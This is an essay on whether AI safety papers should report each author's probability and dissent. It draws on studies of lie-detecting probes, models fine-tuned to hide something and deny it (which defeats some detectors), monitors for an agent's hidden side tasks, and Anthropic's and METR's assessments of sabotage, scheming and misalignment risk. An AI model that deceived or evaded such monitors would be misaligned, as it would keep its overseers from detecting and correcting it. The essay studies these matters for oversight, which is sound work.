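# Reporting authors' probabilities and disagreements in empirical AI safety papers

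## What authors' probabilities are, and what a paper usually says instead

An empirical AI safety paper reports an experiment on a method for making AI systems safer or for detecting when they are unsafe. Such papers usually have several authors, who report their findings and opinions together as "we". The authors may agree on every number in the results and still disagree about whether the method will be useful outside the experiment. They could each give a probability that it will be, give one probability for the group, have those who disagree explain why, or leave the question out of the paper.

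Suppose five people have built a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and estimates whether the model's answer is deceptive. On the models they tested, it caught 91% of the deceptive answers they had planted (95% confidence interval 88% to 94%), and none of the five disputes this. When asked for the probability that the probe will catch at least 80% of planted deceptive answers on a new model family within 12 months, they answer 0.02, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60.

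In their paper, the five authors write "we believe this is a promising approach". They can all agree to this because "promising" doesn't specify a model, a detection rate or a date. But they would have written the same sentence if all five had given a probability of 0.60, or if all five had given 0.02. Readers can't tell from it that three authors think the probe will more likely than not fall short, or that one of those three gives it a one in fifty chance of succeeding.

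The spread is plausible for this kind of method. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. When they prompted 31 models of very different sizes to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. They then fine-tuned models to hide something and deny it. On those models, the three detectors that do not read the model's written reasoning fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. An author could reasonably be more or less hopeful about the next model family, depending on which finding they give more weight. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also found that when their probes met kinds of lie absent from the training data, access to more of the model's layers did not always help, though a larger probe did.

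### A result, a credence and a recommendation

The 91% is a measured result, and the interval around it reflects sampling uncertainty. Machine-learning venues routinely ask for this sort of uncertainty. ICML (2024), one of the field's large conferences, had a checklist question on whether authors had reported error bars, for instance over repeated runs with different random seeds.

Such an interval covers less than it appears to. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI trained probes and tested them on SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an AI agent has an innocent main task and a hidden side task. Their best result there was an AUROC of 98.7%, which means that a randomly chosen bad step got a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one 98.7% of the time. To put 95% intervals on the share of bad steps the probes caught, they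 resampled their episodes with replacement 1,000 times and measured how much the share varied. These intervals show how far the share might have shifted with a different draw of episodes from the same scenarios and models. They don't cover how it might change with models that haven't been trained yet.

The same paper's conclusion nevertheless makes a forecast, "suggesting that probes will remain effective for future models". Hollinsworth and colleagues give reasons for it (their probes improved as the underlying models grew, and they do not depend on the model's written reasoning), but they give no probability, and a reader cannot tell whether the five authors are equally confident. A few lines later, they "strongly recommend" that developers use such probes to monitor any deployment of potentially risky models. Of the measurement, forecast and recommendation on that page, only the measurement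 has an interval.

An interval can also fail to reflect errors in the measurement itself. Cooney and colleagues re-ran an earlier probe study that had reported a headline detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found a discrepancy in the released code that set the alarm threshold, which resampling the original data would not have revealed. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

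The five authors wrote down credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds, and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. The relevant credences here are about usefulness claims, which are claims that a method will deliver a stated benefit beyond the experiment in the paper. Two people can read the same table of results correctly and still have different credences. The 91% is an experimental result, so if two authors report different values for it, at least one has made a mistake.

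A recommendation needs one more ingredient, which is some view of what is at stake. Let installing the probe cost an AI developer an amount C. If the probe clears the 80% bar it averts a loss L, and for simplicity let it avert nothing otherwise. With credence p that it clears the bar, installing it pays on average when p × L is greater than C, that is, when

p > C / L.

If the loss is a hundred times the cost, the threshold is 0.01, and all five authors should recommend the probe, including the one who is nearly sure it will fall short. If the loss is twice the cost, the threshold is 0.5, and only the author whose probability is 0.60 should recommend it. The experiment doesn't determine the loss, L, which depends on how bad one considers the harm, so readers can't infer much from "We strongly recommend" about what any author expects to happen.

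Philosophers of science since Richard Rudner in the 1950s have argued that values enter earlier than that. *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers* (Bright, Dang and Heesen, 2017) argues that, because the step from data to conclusion is uncertain, coauthors who decide that the evidence is good enough to assert something are also deciding which mistakes to risk. Two of the five authors could share a credence of 0.50 and still disagree about whether the word "effective" may go in the abstract. Printing their credences at least separates disagreement about the world from disagreement about acceptable risk.

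### What it takes to check a credence

A forecast can be checked only if it has a resolution criterion, meaning the observation and date that will settle whether the claim came true. "At least 80% of planted deceptive answers, on a new model family, within 12 months" supplies most of a resolution criterion. It still needs a limit on false alarms, since a probe that flags every answer catches every lie. The team would also have to name the model family (or a rule for picking it) and who will run the test. These details can decide the outcome. In the study that Cooney and colleagues re-ran, an 80% threshold would have fallen between the published figure and the corrected one, so the same probe would have passed or failed depending on whose code was used to calculate the figure.

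Most statements about usefulness have nothing like this. Cooney and colleagues are more careful than most. They distinguish a "strong hope", that lie detectors will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several. They conclude that today's detectors fall far short of the strong hope, but that the weak one "remains plausible". This is much more informative than "promising". But one reader will take "plausible" as 0.2 and another as 0.7, and no later event would show that the three authors had been wrong.

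Once the claim is settled, the simplest way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim came true, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. The five authors would score as follows.

| Credence | Brier score if the probe reaches 80% | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
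| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The author at 0.02 has nearly everything to lose if the probe works. The author at 0.50 gets 0.25 whatever happens.

The squaring has a purpose. Suppose an author's real credence is q but she prints p. By her own lights, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what she prints, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so her expected penalty is lowest when she prints what she believes. If the author at 0.02 printed 0.30 to be closer to her colleagues, her expected penalty would rise from about 0.02 to about 0.10. This gives her a reason to be candid only if someone will score the forecasts in a year.

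A Brier score for one event is also weak evidence about the forecaster. Someone is well calibrated if about 30% of the claims they give a probability of 0.30 turn out true, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, but a paper with one usefulness claim supplies only one outcome, which is the same for all five authors. If the probe misses the bar, that doesn't show that the author who gave 0.60 is badly calibrated, since she gave a miss a probability of 0.40.

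Aggregation, or pooling, combines several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule, as when two forecasters who gave 0.2 and 0.4 report their average, 0.3. Whether the pooled figure is better than the individual ones is an empirical question. Dissent is a member's refusal to endorse the group's conclusion, as when the author who gave 0.02 declines to call the probe promising. A minority report is a dissenter's written explanation, printed in the paper beside the majority's view.

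### Why disagreement drops out of the text

Papers already give some information about each author. Cooney and colleagues state at the end who conceived the project, who ran which experiments and who gave guidance. They do not state what each author thought about the two hopes, and hardly anyone would expect them to, partly because of the usual rules of authorship.

The fullest statement of those rules comes from medicine. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets four conditions that every author must meet. An author must contribute substantially to the work's design or data, draft the text or review it critically, approve the final version for publication, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. In large groups, each named author must also have full confidence in the accuracy and integrity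 of the others' work. The list of changes in ICMJE's January revision of its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026) includes AI use, data access and scientific misconduct, but not the authorship criteria. Machine learning has a looser counterpart in the handbook of NeurIPS (2026), another of the field's large conferences, which makes authors responsible for a paper's entire content.

None of this requires co-authors to agree about the future. The five could all approve the sentence "our credences were 0.02, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60", because it is true. The pressure to agree comes from how people draft papers. Bright and colleagues, drawing partly on their own experience, describe a process in which some authors write the sections nearest their expertise, and then each co-author can veto a claim or reword it until she is willing to assert it. Under that process, the five couldn't settle on "The probe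 will probably generalise", because three of them think it won't, or on "The probe will probably not generalise", because one thinks it will. They would end up with wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

Bright and colleagues read the ICMJE text as requiring unanimity, which they think is too strict. They argue that a group need not believe what it asserts in a paper, and that a sentence should go in if a majority of the authors supports it, provided that the resulting sentences are consistent. (A note on the first page of their own paper confirms that at least two of the three authors support each proposition in it.) Under this rule, the probe team would assert that the probe will probably miss the 80% mark, by three votes to one, with the author at 0.50 undecided. That is more informative than "promising", but it would still hide the difference between 0.02 and 0.40, and the author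 at 0.60 would be listed as an author of a forecast she rejects.

Some authors who disagree with their paper's text take their names off it. When the CDF collaboration, which ran a particle detector at Fermilab, posted a contested result in 2008, nearly a third of its roughly 600 scientists refused to sign. Others sign anyway. Bright and colleagues cite the biologist Richard Lewontin, who wrote a famous 1979 paper with Stephen Jay Gould. Readers had no way of knowing that Lewontin did not completely agree with its more polemical parts until he said so in an interview decades later.

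Coauthors do sometimes disagree openly within a paper, but the cases are memorable because they are unusual. Users of the question-and-answer site Academia Stack Exchange (2018) looked for precedents and found a handful. Two economists, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, each wrote their own concluding comments to a joint paper. The case closest to AI safety is from cryptography, where Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that a scheme with a security proof in a standard idealised model can still be insecure in the real world. They agreed on the theorem, but at the end of the paper each gave his own opinion of what such proofs are worth. Goldreich thought they were no evidence of real-world security, while the other two thought they were imperfect but better than nothing. One answer gave the more usual advice to keep contested interpretations out of the paper and write a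 separate opinion piece afterwards.

There are four main positions on what AI safety papers should do instead, if anything. The first is that a paper should print each author's probability and any dissenters' reasons. The second is that the authors should agree on one group statement in calibrated language, meaning words such as "likely" whose numerical ranges they fix in advance. The third is that authors should leave out their probabilities and report what they measured and where those results may not hold. The fourth is that a structured panel should consider the question, with its members giving their probabilities under a documented procedure for reducing known biases.

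## How AI safety documents report staff judgement now

Printing each author's credence is not a standard part of an empirical AI safety paper. Neither Cooney and colleagues nor Hollinsworth and colleagues did it, but two papers are too few to show how rare the practice is. The closest equivalents are in the safety documents that AI companies release about their models, and in outside reviews of those documents. Staff there judge whether a model has become dangerous, not whether a safety method will work. But someone still has to combine several people's beliefs into one published sentence, and a few of these documents show how that was done.

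### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that requires extra safeguards when a model has certain capabilities. In early 2026, one threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

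Anthropic had been using automated research tasks to rule out this capability, but Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of them by its release in February 2026, so they were no longer much use for this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, therefore based the decision mainly on a survey of the company's staff.

Sixteen members of technical staff took part in the survey. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). The system card sets the threshold at a probability of over 50%. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users of the models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general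 research and infrastructure. It acknowledged the drawback that someone who has barely used a model can't have a well-informed opinion of it.

Eleven people answered that replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of those five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card's summary of results then gives the count as 0 of 16, and Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) includes the sentence "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

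Anthropic published the first answers on page 186 of the system card, but the statement that none of the 16 believed it is on page 14. A paragraph after that statement, Anthropic adds that some respondents felt Opus 4.6 would already qualify "given sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling". Both can be true, because sufficiently powerful scaffolding might take longer than three months to build. But page 14 doesn't show how many people held the second view or how confident they were. Anthropic did call this rule-out more tenuous than for any previous model, and as a precaution it wrote the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required.

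Even a perfectly reported count would say little about credences, because each answer narrows a person's credence only to a range. Suppose "unlikely" means anything from 0 to 0.5, "likely" means 0.5 to 1, and "already possible" counts as 1. The lowest average credence that fits the first sixteen answers is

(11 × 0 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 0.22,

and the highest is

(11 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 0.66.

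If all sixteen had answered "unlikely", their average probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. So "0 of 16" is consistent with staff thinking replacement is nearly impossible or close to a coin flip. If a safeguard against an automated researcher would avert losses a hundred times its cost, the threshold for adopting it is 0.01, as it was for the lie-detecting probe, and sixteen answers of "under 50%" aren't enough to decide whether to adopt it.

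### METR's objections

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, raised this problem and several others in May 2026. It had access to the survey questions, which Anthropic hadn't published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades each disagreement by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change Anthropic's key conclusion, a significant one introduces meaningful uncertainty about some claim, and a critical one puts the key conclusion in doubt. METR found no critical issues.

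The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR graded this as a significant issue because the answers to that question alone were consistent with any risk from 0% to 50%.

METR gave the same grade to its doubt that staff could answer well at all. It had run randomised trials of how AI tools affect software developers' productivity, which had left it sceptical that people are calibrated when surveys ask about AI's effect on their work. It was more sceptical still that they could judge how much a model they had hardly used could improve with better scaffolding. A finer scale would not solve this problem, because someone who would have ticked "unlikely" without much thought can write "3%" just as carelessly.

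The wording of the survey may also have encouraged low answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this label could anchor people's estimates to the expectation they had just read. It considered the framing a minor issue and did not object to telling staff what the survey was for.

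METR also graded the follow-ups as minor. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure. Even without pressure, following up with only one side can bias a count. If people misread the question in both directions, contacting the five who gave high answers corrects only the mistakes that made the model look more capable. Nobody asked the other eleven, one of whom might have been imagining a harder threshold than the real one or might have become less sceptical on reflection.

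METR's most concrete objection was that Anthropic's summary counted a missing response as a negative one. In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly said that the threshold had not been met, and that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed more accurate wording: one participant did not answer the question directly, and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR graded this as a significant issue in its original review but left it out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It dropped a smaller complaint for the same reason. The survey had asked about "modest" scaffolding improvements, and the Risk Report omitted the word "modest", which made the staff's answers seem to rule out more than they did.

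Sixteen responses is also a small number, which METR listed as another minor issue. Suppose that one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model would probably qualify. A random sample of 16 would miss all of them with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. (Anthropic's sample was not random, so this is only a rough guide.)

METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of each respondent's access to the model and how long they had had it. METR made no recommendation about the one-sided follow-ups. Anthropic could have contacted some of the eleven as well, or printed the answers from before and after follow-up side by side wherever it reported the result.

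Anthropic asked sixteen respondents whether a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. One of METR's objections to the argument was that AI could greatly speed up research without doing so, for instance if it wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Even perfectly calibrated answers to the survey would not have ruled this out.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded mostly by its own tests of the model and by the fact that Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. The review has separate columns for whether METR agrees with a claim and whether the analysis supports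 it. If METR and Anthropic had each published only a probability, the two numbers might have been nearly identical, and readers would not have learned that METR thought the survey was weak evidence.

### The next survey and later system cards

Anthropic surveyed staff again for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published on April 7, reports that one of 18 participants thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic wrote that it suspected these numbers would fall "with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it held no such dialogue and published the first answers. METR had sent Anthropic its draft list of disagreements on March 25, though the dates alone don't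 establish that this prompted the change.

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, yet the share of staff whose first answer was high fell from 5 of 16 (31%) to 5 of 18 (28%). Perhaps staff had become more demanding about what it takes to replace a colleague, the slightly different question drew different answers, or the second group was more sceptical. The drop may also mean nothing, because one person's answer moves the result by about six percentage points in surveys of this size.

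By then the survey also had a smaller role. A new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy had replaced the old threshold with a more demanding one, which a model would meet if it could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's main stated reason for thinking Mythos Preview fell short was its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, based on talking to employees and watching how they worked. Anthropic conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". It held the conclusion with less confidence than for any prior model, but gave no probability for Mythos Preview or any earlier model.

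Later system cards included outside judgement and a numerical estimate. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 contained a summary by METR (2026), based mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire completed by Anthropic, an interview with one staff member, and background information on earlier models. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the later card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.5. If such an estimate is wrong, the size of the error can be measured, which is not possible for a statement like "less confidence than for any prior model".

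### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic states its overall conclusions about risk in words. In October 2025 it judged the risk of its deployed models taking harmful actions on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 it called the risk for Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it still called the risk for Mythos Preview "very low", though it judged it to be "higher than for previous models".

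Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The risk from automated research stayed at "low", although the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction" in that rating.

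Readers can tell from this that Anthropic thinks one risk has grown, but not by how much. If "very low" covered everything up to 1%, a ninefold rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would leave the label unchanged, while a much smaller rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would change it. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, avoids some of this problem by publishing numerical ranges for words such as "likely".

Ratings given in words cause a different problem when an argument requires arithmetic, as the August report's argument about misalignment does. The report divides unintended misalignment into three kinds and treats the risk from each as the product of, roughly, how likely that kind is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely the harm is to get past Anthropic's defences. The ratings are as follows.

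| Kind of misalignment | Ratings of the factors |
|---|---|
| Already known | high, low, low |
| Unknown, and present across a wide range of situations | very low, no rating, somewhat low |
| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | low, low |

In the last row, low times low is 0.01 if "low" means 0.1, but 0.0001 if it means 0.01. Two readers whose interpretations of "low" differ by a factor of ten therefore get results that differ by a factor of a hundred, and the gap widens with each further term. It is also unclear whether to call the product "low" or "very low", because the boundary between them isn't defined.

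Giving the words numerical ranges would leave three problems. One factor is an amount of harm, which has to be measured in something such as lives or money, so "low" there can't mean the same as "low" for a probability. One factor in the middle row has no rating, so nobody can work out that product, or the sum of the three, without supplying a value. Several of the ratings also assume that current models are unlikely to be able to scheme without Anthropic noticing. If that is wrong, several factors go up together, and multiplying the existing ratings would understate the risk.

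Anthropic's conclusion may still be right. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low. But they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Reporting the risk only as "low" leaves out these reservations.

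The same August report shows that a public statement can leave out uncertainty even when it includes a number. Anthropic wrote there that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a true factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed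 the company's early warning threshold. A central estimate with a range would have shown readers how close to 2 the speedup might be.

### Separate reviews and separate forecasts

Some documents show disagreement by publishing it under different names. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed very little risk of sabotage. Two other Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote a signed internal review, which Anthropic released with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both sets of reviewers could read the passages that Anthropic (2025) had redacted from the public version, and Anthropic asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

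This resembles a minority report, except that the reviewers did not write the text they criticise. They can be specific because they don't need the authors to agree to their wording. But readers can't tell from a review whether the main report's four authors disagreed with one another.

METR's later reviews also record changes of mind. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one for the February 11 text and one for the March 3 text, with an appendix on how they differed. It did the same with its review of the staff survey, so the objection about the sixteenth respondent is still on record even though METR withdrew it from the updated version.

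How much weight such a review deserves depends partly on the company's power to veto or redact it. Anthropic had the right to veto both METR's review of the survey and the October 2026 review of the misalignment section, though METR reported that Anthropic redacted nothing in either. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more internal data and was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers got the judgement without most of the reasons for it. METR added that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted material. Outside review is also optional in some cases. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which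 helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

Individual views sometimes appear outside the official document. Brinsa reports that "most METR staff who worked on the assessment" thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, implying that some of the staff did not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave her own view in a separate post, which Mowshowitz quotes. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. Her view is stronger than METR's official statement that a crossing was plausible, but that statement was about the models of July and she was writing in November.

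In 2022, DeepMind's alignment team used a more systematic format, publishing tables of how far its members agreed with each of a list of arguments that advanced AI would lead to human extinction. The answers were anonymous and sorted in each row from agreement to disagreement, so readers could see how divided the team was on an argument but could not trace one person's answers across the table. This format lets team members dissent at little personal risk. But nobody can later score the answers against events, because they are degrees of agreement with arguments rather than probabilities of dated events.

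The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, comes closest to publishing a credence for each author. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, named authors give separate forecasts. All of them now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Scoring these forecasts will require the authors to agree on what counts as "virtually all tasks". If AI has not reached that level before 2028, the 65% forecast will have a Brier score of about 0.42 and the 35% forecast about 0.12.

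## The case for printing each author's probability and reasons for dissent

Seeing coauthors' separate views helps readers mainly when coauthors privately disagree with something in their paper. Evidence from medicine suggests that they often do. In *The hidden research paper* (2002), Richard Horton, who edited *The Lancet*, compared ten of the journal's articles with what their authors told him when he asked.

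### What ten papers left out

Horton asked the 54 people named on the articles six questions. According to an early summary in the Peer Review Congress' *2001 Abstracts*, the questions covered the study's key findings, strengths, weaknesses, fit with the rest of the evidence, implications, and what research should come next. Thirty-six (67%) replied. Horton compared each person's answers with their colleagues' and with the published text.

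When Horton asked researchers directly, they often admitted important weaknesses that their article didn't mention. Members of the same team frequently disagreed about how important their findings were, what they implied and what to study next, and the articles usually left this out. Horton concluded that a paper "rarely represents the opinions of those scientists whose work it reports". The disagreements about importance and implications resemble the one in the probe team.

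The study is small, and Horton chose the ten articles himself instead of sampling at random, so it can't show how common the problem is even in *The Lancet*. The 18 people who didn't reply may have been more content with their papers than those who did, or less involved in them. People asked to name a study's weaknesses will probably name some. Horton also didn't ask for probabilities, so we can't tell whether coauthors who disagreed would have given 0.4 and 0.6 or 0.02 and 0.6. Still, by asking authors separately, he learned things that a careful reader could not have learned from their articles.

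In the 2001 summary, which had complete data for only five teams, people who had done less of the writing were more critical of the study's design, and their criticisms didn't make it into the article. The abstract of the 2002 paper doesn't include this finding, so it is at most a lead. If it holds in AI safety, the author who drafts the paper and gets most of the credit may also be the least likely to mention its flaws.

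Horton's remedies were modest. He wanted discussion sections with a fixed structure, and he suggested that editors look for ways to recover "the plurality of contributors' opinions".

### Dang's argument

In *Minority Reports* (2023), the philosopher Haixin Dang argues that a majority's text is not enough by itself, and that a group without a consensus should publish a minority report beside it. She and two others had earlier argued that coauthors could settle a paper's claims by majority vote.

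She first argues that when everyone has to agree, the text shrinks to the "lowest common denominator", meaning the most that every member will accept. Her example is the sea-level projection in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report on climate change. The scientists could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add, so they left that contribution out, and the sea later rose well above the projection.

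A majority vote lets a group say more, but it can hide why members voted as they did. Three of the five probe authors think the probe will probably miss the 80% mark. One might think it has learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than the lie. Another might expect the next model family to have an architecture the probe can't read, and the third might doubt that anyone will finish the test within 12 months. "The probe will probably fall short" would fairly report all three views. But the first is a reason to collect new training data, the second to build a different probe, and the third to extend the deadline.

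Dang compares scientific groups with the US Supreme Court, whose justices publish dissents, as well as concurring opinions when they agree with a ruling for different legal reasons. She quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote that nothing was better than an impressive dissent for getting the justice writing the majority opinion to refine and clarify her draft. If this carries over to science, a minority report improves the main text before anyone outside the group reads either.

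The comparison with the Supreme Court is weaker for a small research team. A court has to rule on the case, whereas a paper's authors can leave a question open. Justices also have life tenure and don't need references from each other, but the most junior of the five probe authors might need one from a colleague they disagree with.

### An option that hardly anyone used

Dang's recent example is the Many Smiles Collaboration, which tested whether people's facial expressions influence their emotions. The idea is controversial in psychology, and the project deliberately recruited supporters, critics and people with no strong view. It involved 21 labs and nearly 4,000 participants. The collaborators agreed beforehand that the paper would give the majority's opinion and that anyone who substantially disagreed could publish a dissent as a supplement.

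Nobody did. *'Big team' science challenges us to reconsider authorship* (Coles, DeBruine and colleagues, 2023) reports that the remaining disagreements were minor enough to describe in the main text.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered a similar option for much longer. From 1977 to 2013 it convened panels of experts to settle contested medical questions. Dang counts more than 160 reports from this programme and only three minority reports. The foreword to NIH's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997), which contains one of the three, puts the other two among the 102 earlier conferences. If both counts are right, none of the panels after 1997, nearly 60 of them at least, used the option. (At the earlier rate of three in 103, a run that long would happen by chance nearly one time in five, so later panels weren't necessarily more reluctant.)

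Low use of the option to dissent could mean that it works well, since a majority that expects a dissent may soften its text until the dissenter has no objections left. Members may also have put their reservations in the main text, as they did in Many Smiles, and NIH told readers that its statements might reflect minority viewpoints. The choice of topics may also have reduced disagreement, since NIH typically held these conferences on subjects with a strong body of evidence.

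But the procedure also made it hard to dissent. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, which describes several ways of running expert panels, says that NIH panels aimed for 100% agreement and stayed in seclusion until they had a final text. The panels also had little time. The 1997 panel heard evidence for most of two days, deliberated in private for the rest of the second day and the morning of the third, and released its draft that day. CancerNetwork's *NIH Consensus Development Statement Sparks Rancor* reported that the panel was unanimous. Over the next few weeks, 2 of its 12 members decided that they could not fully agree with the statement. If the panel had published its final text on the third day, NIH would have counted the statement as a consensus.

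So the count of three can't distinguish panels that agreed from panels whose members kept quiet. Asking each member confidentially, as Horton did, would help. When the National Academies reviewed the programme, they recommended printing well-reasoned minority opinions and noting when there were none. That would at least make panels ask about dissent, but a member who disagreed would still have to come forward. Printing every author's probability removes this step. The author whose probability is 0.02 doesn't have to decide whether her doubts amount to dissent, because all five authors give a probability.

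### What two dissenters added in 1997

The 1997 panel had to decide whether to recommend regular mammograms to all women in their forties. The majority estimated that screening reduced deaths from breast cancer by 16% after about ten years, with a confidence interval of 2% to 28%, and concluded that the evidence did not justify a universal recommendation. The two dissenters, Daniel Sullivan and Ruthann Zern, estimated a 17% reduction and thought the evidence was strong enough to recommend screening for all women in this age group.

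The estimates are almost the same, but the minority report shows what the two sides disagreed about. The majority pointed out that many of the women had kept having mammograms after 50, which might account for the benefit. Sullivan and Zern thought the likely biases in the trials made the benefit look smaller than it was. The majority also worried that screening would find very early cancers that might never spread, and that doctors would then treat women who didn't need treatment. Sullivan and Zern replied that nobody could tell which of these cancers would become invasive, and they counted finding them as a benefit.

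They also disagreed about how much evidence a recommendation needs, which no further trial data could settle. The majority held that advice to a whole healthy population requires stronger evidence than advice to one patient, so a doctor might reasonably suggest a mammogram to a woman in her forties without thinking that every woman her age should have one. Sullivan and Zern wrote that they would give 45-year-old women in general the same advice they would give a relative of that age.

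But neither side gave a probability, so a reader can't tell whether the other ten members were nearly certain or whether some of them almost joined the dissent. Supporters of this position want papers to include both, so that readers can see why authors disagree and how confident each one is.

### Cohesion, fringe views and capture

One of the objections Dang considers is that public dissent will break teams apart. She replies that teams already break apart, because an author who disagrees with the majority has to take her name off the paper or leave the project. A minority report lets her stay and keep the credit. Coles and colleagues write that the dissent plan made the Many Smiles collaborators confident that their work would be recognised even if they could not resolve a major disagreement. They also propose that authorship should not imply agreement with every aspect of a project.

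This is encouraging, but it comes from people who favour the plan, and nobody in Many Smiles had to live with a published dissent. The NIH panel did publish one, and all 12 members still agreed that women should get full information and that insurers should pay for mammograms. But a panel like that is convened for a single report, while five people in the same lab would have to write their next paper together.

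Another objection is that minority reports will give fringe views a platform. Dang answers that a group whose members respond to reasons will work out which dissents are legitimate. This seems to me her weakest reply.

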